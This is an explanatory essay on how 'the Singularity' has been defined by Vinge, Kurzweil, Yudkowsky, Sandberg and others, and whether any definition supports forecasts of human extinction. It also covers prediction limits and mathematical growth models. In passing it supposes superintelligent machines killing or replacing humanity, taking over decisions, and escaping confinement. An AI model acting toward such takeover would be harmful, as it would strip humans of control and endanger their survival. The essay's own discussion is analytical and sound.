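# Is the Singularity defined well enough to predict human extinction or succession?

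## What "the Singularity" has meant, and what a prediction needs from a definition

The technological singularity, usually shortened to "the Singularity", is a hypothetical turning point at which technology, above all artificial intelligence, changes human life faster or more deeply than people can follow. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or undefined, as density does at the centre of a black hole. Some people who expect a technological singularity also expect it to cause human extinction, or to leave machines or altered humans in control of the world.

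Writers who predict the Singularity do not all mean the same event. The computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* made the word popular, expects human and machine intelligence to fuse in the 2040s (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025). The successors are arguably still human in Kurzweil's future, but may not be in Vinge's. Two people who agree that "the Singularity will replace humanity" may therefore be predicting different events, and the claim needs a definition that specifies what would make it true before anyone asks how likely it is.

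### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Speculation about runaway technology is older than the word "Singularity". Fisher and Severini report that the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal output to a general "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, and that by 1909 he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. An online collection, *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, goes back to a magazine editor's 1847 remarks on a mechanical calculator.

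The word itself entered the subject through an obituary. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation with his friend and fellow mathematician about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Human affairs in their familiar form could not go on past it. That one sentence is a paraphrase, and it contains no thinking machines, no date and no deaths. What von Neumann contributed was the idea of a break. (The same obituary has a line on his record as a forecaster. Ulam found most of his guesses about the Second World War amazingly correct, but after it von Neumann thought another calamity extremely likely and almost immediate, and there he was wrong.)

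I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, supplied a mechanism in 1965. In a passage quoted in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Good reasoned that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". He does not use the word "singularity" there. Later writers call such a machine a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Writers often conflate two other terms that grew out of the same idea, "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing work that improves AI systems. People may still direct every step, and the improvement need not speed up. An intelligence explosion is a large AI-driven speed-up of AI progress in which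 each system helps to build a better successor.

Vinge connected the name to the mechanism. Fisher and Severini trace the first published claim that a technological singularity was inevitable to his 1983 article, which argued that nobody could yet predict the technical route and that the route did not matter. His 1993 essay added a limit on foresight, saying that people would have to discard their old models of the world at the Singularity. He also wrote that superhuman intelligence was, for him, the essence of the Singularity, and that von Neumann seemed to have had only normal progress in mind. Vinge, who popularized the term, was therefore already at odds with von Neumann, who first used it, about what it meant. Five years later, for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson asked 34 people for written comments and received 13 replies. He wanted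 written comments because conversations on the subject ranged too widely to examine any part of it properly.

Kurzweil added a date, which he extrapolates from an exponential curve of technological progress. He grants that any single technology eventually slows down, but argues that new ones take over and keep overall progress exponential. He defines the Singularity as "a future period" of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, in a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*. Transpolitica distinguishes this from the idea that fast-improving technologies disrupt one business or another, which is a much smaller claim.

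Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same time. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage rate keeps rising without limit, so the doubling times shrink. The quantity becomes infinite at a finite date only if they shrink fast enough. If the doublings take 10 years, then 5, then 2½, halving each time, infinitely many fit into 20 years, and the quantity is infinite at the end. If they take 10 years, then 10/2, then 10/3, then 10/4, the growth rate still rises without limit, but the doubling times add up to an infinite total, so the quantity is finite on every date.

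### Three schools and nine senses

By 2007 the meanings had multiplied enough for the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to sort them, on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He found three schools, each with a modest "core" claim and a "strong" one:

- Accelerating change (Kurzweil). The core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, and that people can therefore predict with fair precision when AI will arrive.
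- The event horizon (Vinge). The core claim is that minds better than human will make the future very strange. The strong claim is that only an equally intelligent mind could know what they would do, which makes the future after them absolutely unpredictable.
- The intelligence explosion (Good, and Yudkowsky himself). The core claim is that smarter minds can build smarter minds. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until superintelligence exists.

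The core claims support one another, but the strong ones tend to conflict. Yudkowsky's example is someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. This contradicts the strong event horizon claim, because it requires predicting what superhuman minds will do. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion claim, because it assumes that progress will keep to its old curve after machines replace neurons in setting its pace. The other two strong claims also conflict with each other, because "the machines will go on improving themselves up to the physical limits" is a prediction about superhuman minds, and an absolute horizon rules out such predictions.

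Yudkowsky took the event horizon to be the original meaning and credited Vinge with coining the word, overlooking von Neumann. His other complaint holds up better. An old FAQ by the Extropians, a futurist group, defined the Singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before its development starts to slow. Yudkowsky objected that this is only a definition, without premises or a conclusion, so it gives no reason to expect anything.

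The definition is nevertheless one of nine that Sandberg (2009) collected from the literature in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Four senses matter most for predictions about humanity's future, and Sandberg's nine fit them only roughly. The first is a prediction limit, the point past which humans cannot foresee events. The second is a mathematical singularity, a finite time at which a quantity in a model goes to infinity. The third is a historical break, a sharp change in the pace of economic or social life, whatever causes it. The fourth is the intelligence explosion.

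| Sandberg's sense | What happens | Nearest of the four senses |
|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and society changes with it | Historical break |
| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of better technology | Historical break |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make still smarter ones | Intelligence explosion |
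| D. Emergence of superintelligence | A mind far beyond the human level comes to exist, by whatever route | The usual result of an intelligence explosion |
| E. Prediction horizon | People can no longer foresee events | Prediction limit |
| F. Phase transition | A new form of organisation appears, for instance machines succeeding humanity | Historical break |
| G. Complexity disaster | Growth brings on a crisis, and different dynamics follow | Historical break |
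| H. Inflexion point | Growth passes its fastest moment and begins to slow | None |
| I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress reaches infinity in finite time | Mathematical singularity |

Senses A and H are close to opposites, since A is about speeding up and H marks the moment when speeding up stops. In other pairs, one sense can hold without the other. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover" in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly and eventually passes it, so superintelligence emerges without any acceleration. He doubts that more than a handful of people believe in infinite progress, and he regrets that the name "singularity" has led critics to dismiss every other sense as physically impossible too. He adds that a singularity might involve one small group or the whole economy, and might happen on a computer timescale or a historical one.

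Even the intelligence explosion, the most specific of the four, has several types. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes one that needs only better software, one that also needs better chip designs, and one that needs AI to improve chip manufacturing as well. Software has the shortest time lags and chip factories the longest, so the three types would look quite different to someone living through them.

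Eden (2016), in *The Technological Singularity*, concedes that the conflicting accounts have made people doubt whether the term means anything, but proposes that every careful account of a singularity due by mid-century shares three features: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. These features describe a family of ideas fairly well, but they work less well as a definition. Sandberg's linear takeover has no acceleration, and von Neumann's remark, which Eden calls canonical, has no superintelligence if Vinge read it correctly. The discontinuity may also last a few hours or several decades, so an observer would have trouble telling whether it had started or when it was over.

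Bostrom dropped the word "Singularity". He wrote that people had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it had acquired an almost religious air of technological utopia. Most of those meanings had no bearing on his argument, so he wrote about the intelligence explosion and machine superintelligence instead. That was probably right for his book, but other people still make forecasts about "the Singularity", and his choice doesn't clarify what they mean by it.

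### Ambiguous, vague or incoherent

A term can be unclear in several ways, and they do unequal damage.

A term is ambiguous if it has several separate meanings, as "bank" does. "The Singularity" is plainly ambiguous. Speakers can easily fix this by saying which meaning they intend. If they don't, people can mistake evidence for one meaning for evidence for another, such as when a chart of economic growth is used to support a claim about self-improving machines. A forecaster can also wait to see which of the nine events occurs and then claim to have predicted that one.

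A term is vague when it has a single meaning with unclear boundaries. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, or how large a gap counts as "far exceeds" in the definition of superintelligence. Critics raise this complaint most readily, but the vagueness is often harmless. The Industrial Revolution has no exact start date, yet Bostrom can still count it as a step change in the rate of growth, comparable to the one that farming brought, and anyone can check the claim by comparing output in 1700 with output in 1900. Whether the revolution began in 1760 or 1780 doesn't affect that comparison, though it would be crucial to a claim about wages in the revolution's first five years. Vagueness spoils a prediction only when the prediction needs more precision than the term provides. A decade of disagreement about which system was the first superintelligence is tolerable if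 the prediction is that humans will die out within a century of its arrival, but not if the prediction is that they will die out within a week.

Incoherence is worse, because an incoherent term, such as "the largest whole number", has conditions that nothing could meet together. No single item on Sandberg's list is incoherent, but combining strong claims can create incoherence. For instance, a speaker might say that the Singularity is the date after which nothing is predictable, and that humanity will predictably die out soon after it. No course of events could fit both claims. The usual repair is to adopt a weaker definition, something like Yudkowsky's core claims, on which the aftermath is only hard to predict in detail. A forecast of extinction is then possible, but it still needs its own argument.

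### Four tests for a prediction

Four questions test whether the concept of the Singularity can support a forecast of human extinction or succession (other beings, usually machines or altered humans, taking humanity's place).

1. Do the people who use the term mean one event?
2. Could an observer tell that it had happened?
3. Can evidence fix its date, or move it?
4. Does its occurrence change the probability of extinction or succession?

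The history above largely shows that the term "the Singularity", used without qualification, does not refer to a single event. The same question remains for each of its separate senses. For example, there are several varieties of intelligence explosion.

An observer needs a resolution criterion, a rule stated in advance for deciding whether a predicted event has occurred. The prediction "Human life will be irreversibly transformed" does not supply one. People alive at the time may see the transformation, but only much later generations could confirm that nothing had reversed it.

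The Singularity might be easy to recognize once it happened and still be impossible to see coming. Vinge named one development that would count against his prediction, which was hardware performance levelling off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, suggests looking for feedback loops with increasing returns, where each advance makes the next one easier, as a sign that accelerating change is under way. He considers it debatable whether fitting curves to past data is a useful way to predict the year.

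The question about probability is the one most often skipped. Write S for the Singularity and E for extinction. Then

P(E) = P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | not S) × P(not S),

where P(E | S) is the probability of extinction if the Singularity happens. Take some invented numbers: an even chance of S, a 20 per cent chance of extinction with it and a 2 per cent chance without. The total is 11 per cent, and news about S matters a good deal. If the chance of extinction is 2 per cent either way, the total stays at 2 per cent however certain the Singularity becomes, and a forecast of its date says nothing about human survival.

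The formula can also mislead when S is ambiguous. Suppose an economist gives 90 per cent to a historical break this century, and an AI researcher gives 50 per cent to extinction if there is an intelligence explosion. Someone who hears both talk of "the Singularity" may multiply the figures and conclude that the chance of extinction is 45 per cent. Neither expert holds that view, because S is a different event in each figure.

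Most definitions of the Singularity also don't imply a high P(E | S). *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) treats the claim that an intelligence explosion will occur as one of three theses that together support a prediction of catastrophe, and allows that weaker versions of them might support a managed or even a utopian outcome. Vinge wrote of the human era ending, but listed physical extinction as one possibility among several. Sandberg's phase transition is the exception, if it means machines succeeding humanity. The probability of succession given the Singularity is then exactly 1 by definition, and all the uncertainty is about whether the Singularity will happen.

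## The Singularity as a limit on what can be predicted

Writers often call the prediction limit an event horizon, after the boundary around a black hole from which no light reaches an outside observer. Whether the limit rules out a forecast of human extinction depends on how much of the future it makes unpredictable, and Vinge gave different answers to that question at different times.

### Vinge's wall across the future

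The idea began as a problem in writing fiction. Vinge's 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence, and the important sequel would have been about the first human raised above that level. When he tried to write something similar, John Campbell, the editor who had published the chimpanzee story, rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge recounted this in a 1987 collection, and the passage is quoted at the start of *Vingean uncertainty*, Arbital's encyclopedia entry on reasoning about smarter minds. Straightforward extrapolation of technology had led him to the problem. He wrote that once minds greater than human exist, history reaches "a kind of singularity" where extrapolation fails and the world passes beyond human understanding.

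Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine Omni as his first attempt at the subject in print. Fisher and Severini report that in this article he called the technical route to the Singularity unpredictable and unimportant. He was nevertheless sure that the Singularity would arrive.

By 1993 Vinge had described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might "wake up" as superhuman intelligences, or large networks might do so together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that the combination counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend largely on hardware, and Vinge based his forecast of the date mainly on its steady improvement. Because an acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results for thirty years,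 he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He could describe what would happen a month or a day after that only by analogy, chiefly with the rise of humankind among the animals.

Vinge thought a human-like mind running a million times faster would be only "weakly" superhuman. People could in principle follow its reasoning if they had long enough. A "strongly" superhuman mind would differ in kind, and he illustrated the gap by asking whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. In his view, strong superhumanity, not speed alone, creates the "opaque wall across the future" that science-fiction writers had already run into.

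Yet Vinge wrote a good deal about what might come after the Singularity. He thought physical extinction might not be the scariest outcome. He pointed to the ways people treat animals, and imagined human-level minds serving as components of larger machines, some of them doing only signal processing. In the best case he could think of, humans would become their own successors and be kind to those who stayed unaltered. People might live as long as the universe allowed, but a mind that lived that long would have to grow until it had little in common with the person it started as. In an interview with Wired, *Singular Visionary*, he called things beyond the Singularity "completely unknowable", and a few questions later he suggested that the Singularity might explain why humanity sees no aliens.

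Part of this tension is only apparent, because someone can list possible futures without knowing which will happen. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) advised programmers to distrust any single grand projection and work out several credible scenarios instead. But parts of his 1993 essay go further than listing possibilities. Vinge argued that confining a superhuman mind would fail, and that rules strict enough to make one safe would also make it less able, so competition would favour the dangerous kind. He thought people could set initial conditions that made the outcome less hostile to them, though he admitted it might not be clear which conditions to set. These claims make no sense if nothing can be known about what follows the Singularity, so he seems to have been working with a weaker claim than "unknowable".

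### The argument against forecasting extinction

The objection to extinction forecasts has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The Singularity is the point past which humans cannot predict events.
2. Human extinction or succession would happen past that point.
3. So humans cannot predict extinction or succession.

The second premise is false for some of the ways humanity might end. In a 2007 talk, summarised in the Long Now Foundation's *what if the singularity does not happen*, Vinge described a nuclear war, involving no superhuman mind, that sends humanity back to the Stone Age, after which it slowly dwindles to nothing. He had also imagined two states racing to build the first superintelligence, each spying on the other and taking growing risks in the final hours. He thought this might cause a real extinction, which could come just before the Singularity. Succession could also begin early,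 if machines take over decisions while they are still no cleverer than people. The premise does hold for the scenario most people have in mind, in which superintelligent machines kill or replace humanity, so the argument can't be dismissed on this ground alone.

The first premise could mean that prediction beyond the Singularity is impossible, or only that it is difficult. *Hear that?* (Dvorsky 2011), a futurist's defence of the Singularity, allows both readings when it describes a horizon beyond which prediction becomes "difficult, if not impossible". The conclusion follows if prediction is impossible, but that is an extremely strong claim. Astronomers can calculate the eclipses of the year 2100, for example, and superhuman minds would make those calculations wrong only if they deliberately moved the Moon. The weaker reading is easy to accept, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because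 people often make difficult predictions and are sometimes right.

The usual argument for the strong reading, in the Alignment Forum's summary of Vinge's view, is that a predictor must be at least as smart as the agent it predicts. Chess is a good test of this claim.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers therefore gave up the ability to foresee its exact moves when they built a program that played better than they did, but they still knew that it would try to win. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* describes the resulting state of mind, called Vingean uncertainty, in which people become surer of the final result and less sure of the next move as they grow more confident of a program's strength.

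In *Belief in Intelligence* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky considers a chess game between Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves, and in any position he would guess the same move for either player, but he still expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city, he can predict that the car will stop at the airport without being able to predict the turns.

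Arbital makes the point more exact with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose that someone facing Deep Blue assigns a probability to each of its possible moves, and that RandomBlue picks its moves at random using those same probabilities. The person's predictions for any single move are the same against both opponents, but their predictions about the result are very different, because RandomBlue will sooner or later play a terrible move that Deep Blue would have rejected. A surprising move by Deep Blue probably means that it has found something the person missed, whereas a surprising move by RandomBlue means that the person can expect to win sooner. Someone who cannot predict Deep Blue's moves can therefore still know something about the outcome that their move probabilities leave out.

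The strong reading of the first premise therefore fails, at least as a general rule about smarter minds. But skill makes an agent more likely to get what it wants, and an observer can infer very little from that skill about what the agent wants. The chess example works because everyone knows that a chess player is trying to win. If an equally strong master might have decided to lose, perhaps to flatter a patron, a spectator who didn't know his decision could no longer use his strength to predict the winner. Similarly, we can predict that the friend's car will reach the airport because we know the friend has agreed to go there.

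This limits how far Vingean uncertainty can support a forecast of extinction. Someone who predicts that a superintelligence would kill everyone must assume either that it would want humans dead or that it would want something else and not care whether they survived. The prediction rests on that assumption about its goals. The superintelligence's ability explains why it would succeed, and the Singularity, as a limit on prediction, adds no support for the forecast.

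Arbital's partial answer to this is that people can sometimes be surer of an agent's methods than of its goals. Someone who found a huge alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. If almost any goal requires energy and materials, a forecaster may need only a fairly loose claim about goals, but that claim still needs its own defence.

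### The 1998 discussion

Many of these points came up when Hanson collected comments on Vinge's concept in 1998 and then opened a two-week debate on the Extropians' mailing list. Vinge was surprised that this group mostly doubted his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. In his experience, the most common objection was that machines could never equal humans.

In his comment, Nick Bostrom separated three claims that people conflated: that change would become extremely fast (he called this "Verticality"), that superintelligence would arrive, and that what followed would be unpredictable. If the first two came true and the third didn't, one could say either that there had been no Singularity or that there had been one and Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question but wanted it settled, as would anyone who has to decide whether a forecast came true.

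Bostrom also thought it was a mistake to include unpredictability in the definition. Doing so implies that people *cannot* know much about the world after the Singularity, which is a stronger claim than that they know little about it. If they couldn't, nobody would have a reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since nobody could anticipate how any present action would affect the world after it. He predicted that a superintelligence would start colonising space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing agents, he thought a forecaster could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. And since people would build the first superintelligence, its values would probably be theirs unless they made a serious mistake, so a forecaster could list the values its likely builders held and work out where each would lead. He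 granted that this might not reveal much detail. Someone who knew that a superintelligence wanted to maximise pleasure still wouldn't know what physical arrangement of matter does that.

These predictions are good evidence that people can reason past the horizon, but they don't come from the concept of the Singularity. The colonisation forecast assumes an agent that wants more resources, and the forecast about values assumes that builders get what they intended. Bostrom wrote that nothing was implausible about a superintelligence devoted to turning the universe into park benches, except that it was hard to see why anyone would build one. A reader who expects builders to make something like that by mistake can accept his method and reach a much more pessimistic forecast.

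Hanson disputed Vinge's claim that people cannot see past the Singularity. Vinge had compared humans trying to understand superhumans to goldfish trying to understand humans. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas people have general language and a science of minds, and can grasp at least the general nature of minds more capable than their own. He thought foresight would fade into a "fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than stop abruptly at the Singularity. He asked Vinge to disown the word "unknowable", which he said had stopped many clever people from thinking about what came next.

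Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" in reply. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he increasingly found a more level-headed picture of superhuman minds plausible, and he thought a milder claim was very credible. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, soon mostly accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and found it hard to object to his replacement, "qualitatively less understandable". Nine days later Vinge had reduced his concept to two points. A few more years of technical progress could plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence, and its existence would produce forms of progress that people would understand less well than past advances. He added that this left the post-human environment "not at all specified or restricted". Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, then gave up on the debate. To him, Vinge seemed to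 mean only that big changes would come with superhumans, and his dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast were not part of the concept.

That is a little unfair to Vinge, since the first of his two points could turn out to be false. But the exchange considerably weakens the argument against forecasting extinction. Its first premise is that humans cannot predict past the Singularity, and when pressed, the person most associated with the idea retreated to the claim that humans would understand less.

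### Neither alarm nor comfort

Some people may still hold the absolute version, that nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity. If that is true, the Singularity supports neither a prediction of extinction nor a prediction of survival. It would be equally wrong to conclude from our ignorance that the doomsayers are mistaken or that everyone should expect the worst.

People can't predict a coin toss, but they can give heads a probability of 50 per cent because they know a lot about coins. Without such knowledge about the Singularity, the probability of extinction depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities. Giving extinction and survival equal weight puts extinction at 50 per cent. Splitting survival into survival with humans in control and survival without human control, and giving all three outcomes equal weight, lowers extinction to 33 per cent, although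 nothing about the world has changed.

Admitting complete ignorance instead leaves a very wide range for the chance of extinction. Suppose again that the Singularity has an even chance of happening and that the chance of extinction without it is 2 per cent. If the chance of extinction *with* it could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, the total chance lies anywhere from 1 to 51 per cent.

A better argument for alarm is that if the Singularity means the old models of the world no longer apply, humanity's survival so far is much weaker evidence that extinction is unlikely. That is a good reason to be less confident of survival than the record alone would suggest. But it gives no particular reason to expect extinction, and someone could argue on the same grounds that past extinctions of other species are a poor guide too. People may reasonably take precautions because the stakes are so high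 and the range of possible outcomes is so wide, even without a forecast of what will happen.

### Horizons that move and limits that stay

How long we remain unable to predict what lies beyond the Singularity depends on why we can't predict it. Some limits depend on the observer, as a sailor's horizon moves with the ship. Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators, preferred "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer. He said that for most people the Singularity had already arrived, since they could no longer understand where their civilisation was going. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge on "horizon" v "singularity"*, agreed that someone who became greater than human would be right to see the change as a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" partly because the change might be too large for anyone to come through it as the same person. A child develops from an embryo,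 he pointed out, but it would be odd to call the child an embryo that had crossed a horizon.

A limit on prediction can also hold for every observer. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about five, so 12 bounces multiply it by roughly 244 million. By then, an uncertainty the width of an atom has grown to a couple of centimetres, about the size of the disks. Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than the width of an atom, so no intelligence, however great, can predict its path beyond 12 bounces.

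Limits like this can't define the Singularity, because they applied before there were any computers and would apply equally to a superintelligence. They also don't rule out coarser predictions. Nobody can predict which disk the pinball will hit on its fifteenth bounce, but it will end up in the drain. It is often hard to tell how close people already are to such a limit. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten notes that forecasters can't predict the weather six months ahead, but can now predict it six days ahead, a major improvement on 1990. They can also say in advance whether a strong El Niño is likely. The limit might be just beyond what forecasters can do today, or very far beyond it.

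Extinction is a coarse outcome, like a pinball eventually draining, rather than a detail like the ball's fifteenth bounce. Chaos therefore doesn't rule out forecasting extinction, although it may well rule out forecasting the day or the method.

### The prediction limit and the four tests

Defining the Singularity as a limit on prediction does badly on the first test, which asks whether people who use the term mean the same event. An absolute barrier to prediction is different from a loss of understanding, and if the barrier is relative to an observer, each observer has their own horizon.

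An observer would also struggle to tell that the limit had been reached. One possible resolution criterion is to ask forecasters a fixed set of questions about the coming year, every year, and declare a prediction limit when their answers become no better than guesses. This would detect a collapse of foresight, but a world war might cause one too. The rule would also have to say whether forecasters may consult an AI. If a superhuman system made good forecasts and explained them to people, those people could predict further ahead than anyone before them, just when unaided people could predict least. The limit may also be hard to date. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, distinguished a hard takeoff, which might take under 100 hours and come without obvious warning, from a soft one, which would take years and whose exact beginning and end might be "a matter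 of debate".

Vinge's date range of 2005 to 2030 is clear enough, but it applies to the creation of superhuman intelligence, as do the warning signs he suggested. In 1993 he expected automation to replace higher and higher-level jobs, and in his USENIX talk he expected programming to become partly "an exercise in training/teaching", which fairly describes how developers now make AI systems. Such signs may show that superhuman intelligence is getting closer, but not how much people will be able to foresee once it exists.

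If the absolute version is right, we can't say whether the Singularity changes the probability of extinction or succession. The weaker version mostly widens the range of answers. Vinge saw many reasons for hope if the takeoff was soft, but found it "very difficult to muster optimism" about a hard one, because events might then move too fast for people to plan. Both takeoffs lead to the same strange world beyond the limit of prediction, so his estimate of the danger depended on the speed of the transition rather than on that limit.

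## The Singularity as growth that reaches infinity in finite time

The mathematical sense of "Singularity" is the only one of the four with an exact definition. A quantity in a model has a singularity at a time t* if it passes every finite level before t*. In models of AI progress, the quantity A measures capability or efficiency, and the modeller supplies a rule for how fast A grows at each level. Small changes to the rule can move the singularity from next year to the next millennium, or remove it.

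### One equation, three kinds of growth

Most modellers start from the rule

dA/dt = kA^r,

where dA/dt is the speed at which A grows, k is a positive constant, and the exponent r sets how strongly progress feeds on itself. When A doubles, its speed doubles too if r is 1, quadruples if r is 2, and rises by only about 41 per cent if r is ½.

To solve the equation, collect the A terms on one side, as A^(−r) dA = k dt, and integrate from the starting level A₀ at time 0. If r is exactly 1, the result is A = A₀e^(kt), which is exponential growth. For any other r it is

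A^(1−r) = A₀^(1−r) − (r − 1)kt.

If r is below 1, the right-hand side keeps rising and A is finite on every date. A then grows roughly as a power of time, in a straight line if r is 0 and as t² if r is ½. If r is above 1, the right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at

t* = 1 / [(r − 1)kA₀^(r−1)].

The left-hand side is now A raised to a negative power, which is zero only if A is infinite, so t* is the date of the singularity.

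Suppose that A starts at 1 and is growing at 10 per cent a year. If the exponent r is 2, then A = 10/(10 − t). A reaches 2 after five years, 10 after nine years and 100 after 9.9 years, and becomes infinite at year ten. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Exponential growth from the same start would bring A to only 2.7 by year ten. But the date depends heavily on r. With the same starting growth rate, the singularity comes after 20 years if r is 1.5, 100 years if r is 1.1, and 1,000 years if r is 1.01. The roboticist Hans Moravec had been surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he found that any exponent even slightly above 1 would do, though the singularity might be very far away.

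### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Progress need not follow a power of A at all. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the more general rule dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞.

A has a singularity at t* if this integral is finite; otherwise, A does not reach infinity in finite time. The growth rate f must stay above zero as A grows, because otherwise A levels off. For f(A) = kA^r, the integral is finite exactly when r is above 1, which agrees with the solution above.

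*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) defines an AI singularity as capability reaching infinity in finite time, but it also counts a second case, in which capability stays finite while its growth rate becomes infinite at some critical level. So even the exact sense covers two events, although most modellers mean only the first.

With the power rule, everything faster than an exponential has a singularity. Ord shows that this isn't true in general. His counterexample is

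dA/dt = A log A.

If dA/dt = A log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so the growth is super-exponential. But the time A takes to reach a given level is found by integrating 1/(A log A), which gives log(log A). This also rises without limit, though extremely slowly, so A never reaches infinity in finite time. The solution is A = A₀^(e^t), a double exponential. Starting from 10, A is about 500 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and a 21-digit number after three. A rule of this kind produces doublings that take 10 years, then 10/2, then 10/3.

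Growth only slightly faster than exponential can reach infinity in finite time. Moravec found that dx/dt = x(1 + log x) has no singularity, but that squaring the logarithm produces one. Multiplying the right-hand side of the original equation by further factors, such as log(log x), gives triple and quadruple exponentials, which are still finite at every date. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 makes x infinite in finite time.

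Kurzweil preferred the A log A form because it has no singularity. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, he said he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. He also had an argument for the form itself, which Sandberg quotes. Kurzweil thought the internet's value to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users, n, rather than in proportion to it, so its total value grows as n log n. Ord independently arrived at a similar argument about AI researchers who each learn a little from the others. He adds that any duplication of work, or any tendency for ideas to get harder to find, could easily push growth below A log A.

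The argument from a finite world is weaker than it looks. In Kurzweil's earlier model, knowledge grows as a double exponential because computing resources grow at a steady exponential rate. Sandberg saw no reason why more knowledge wouldn't also speed up the growth of those resources, and if it did, the singularity would return. He found that economists similarly chose equations for the growth of knowledge that rule out an explosion. One argument he describes requires that knowledge neither become infinite in finite time nor start from zero at a finite date in the past. Under the power rule, only an exponent of 1 meets both requirements. Sandberg replied that a highly simplified model needn't hold for all time. A rule that leads to infinity could still describe the next twenty years better than one that doesn't.

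### Computers that speed up computing

Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, produced an early model of AI progress with a singularity. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, with the human community alone as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Then

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = ac.

The first equation says that money spent at a rate R buys artificial researchers, and buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. According to the second, a larger community makes computing cheaper faster. Solomonoff chose the constant a so that people working alone would double the computing power per dollar every four years. Together the equations give

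dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R,

and the c² makes this behave much like the power rule with an exponent of 2. The community becomes infinite at any positive rate of spending. If R is 1, enough to buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price, infinity arrives after roughly 4½ years. It takes about 11 years if R is 0.1 and 21½ if R is 0.01. Cutting spending a hundredfold delays the date less than fivefold.

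Solomonoff guessed that around 2025, forty years after he wrote, ten thousand machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, would cost 100 million dollars. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on would reach what he called the "infinity point" about 11 years later. He didn't expect anything infinite to happen. He wrote that infinities like this usually mean that the equations stop being valid as the date approaches, and he thought the critical assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. He predicted instead that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. In his equation, growth passes a hundredfold only about six weeks before it becomes infinite.

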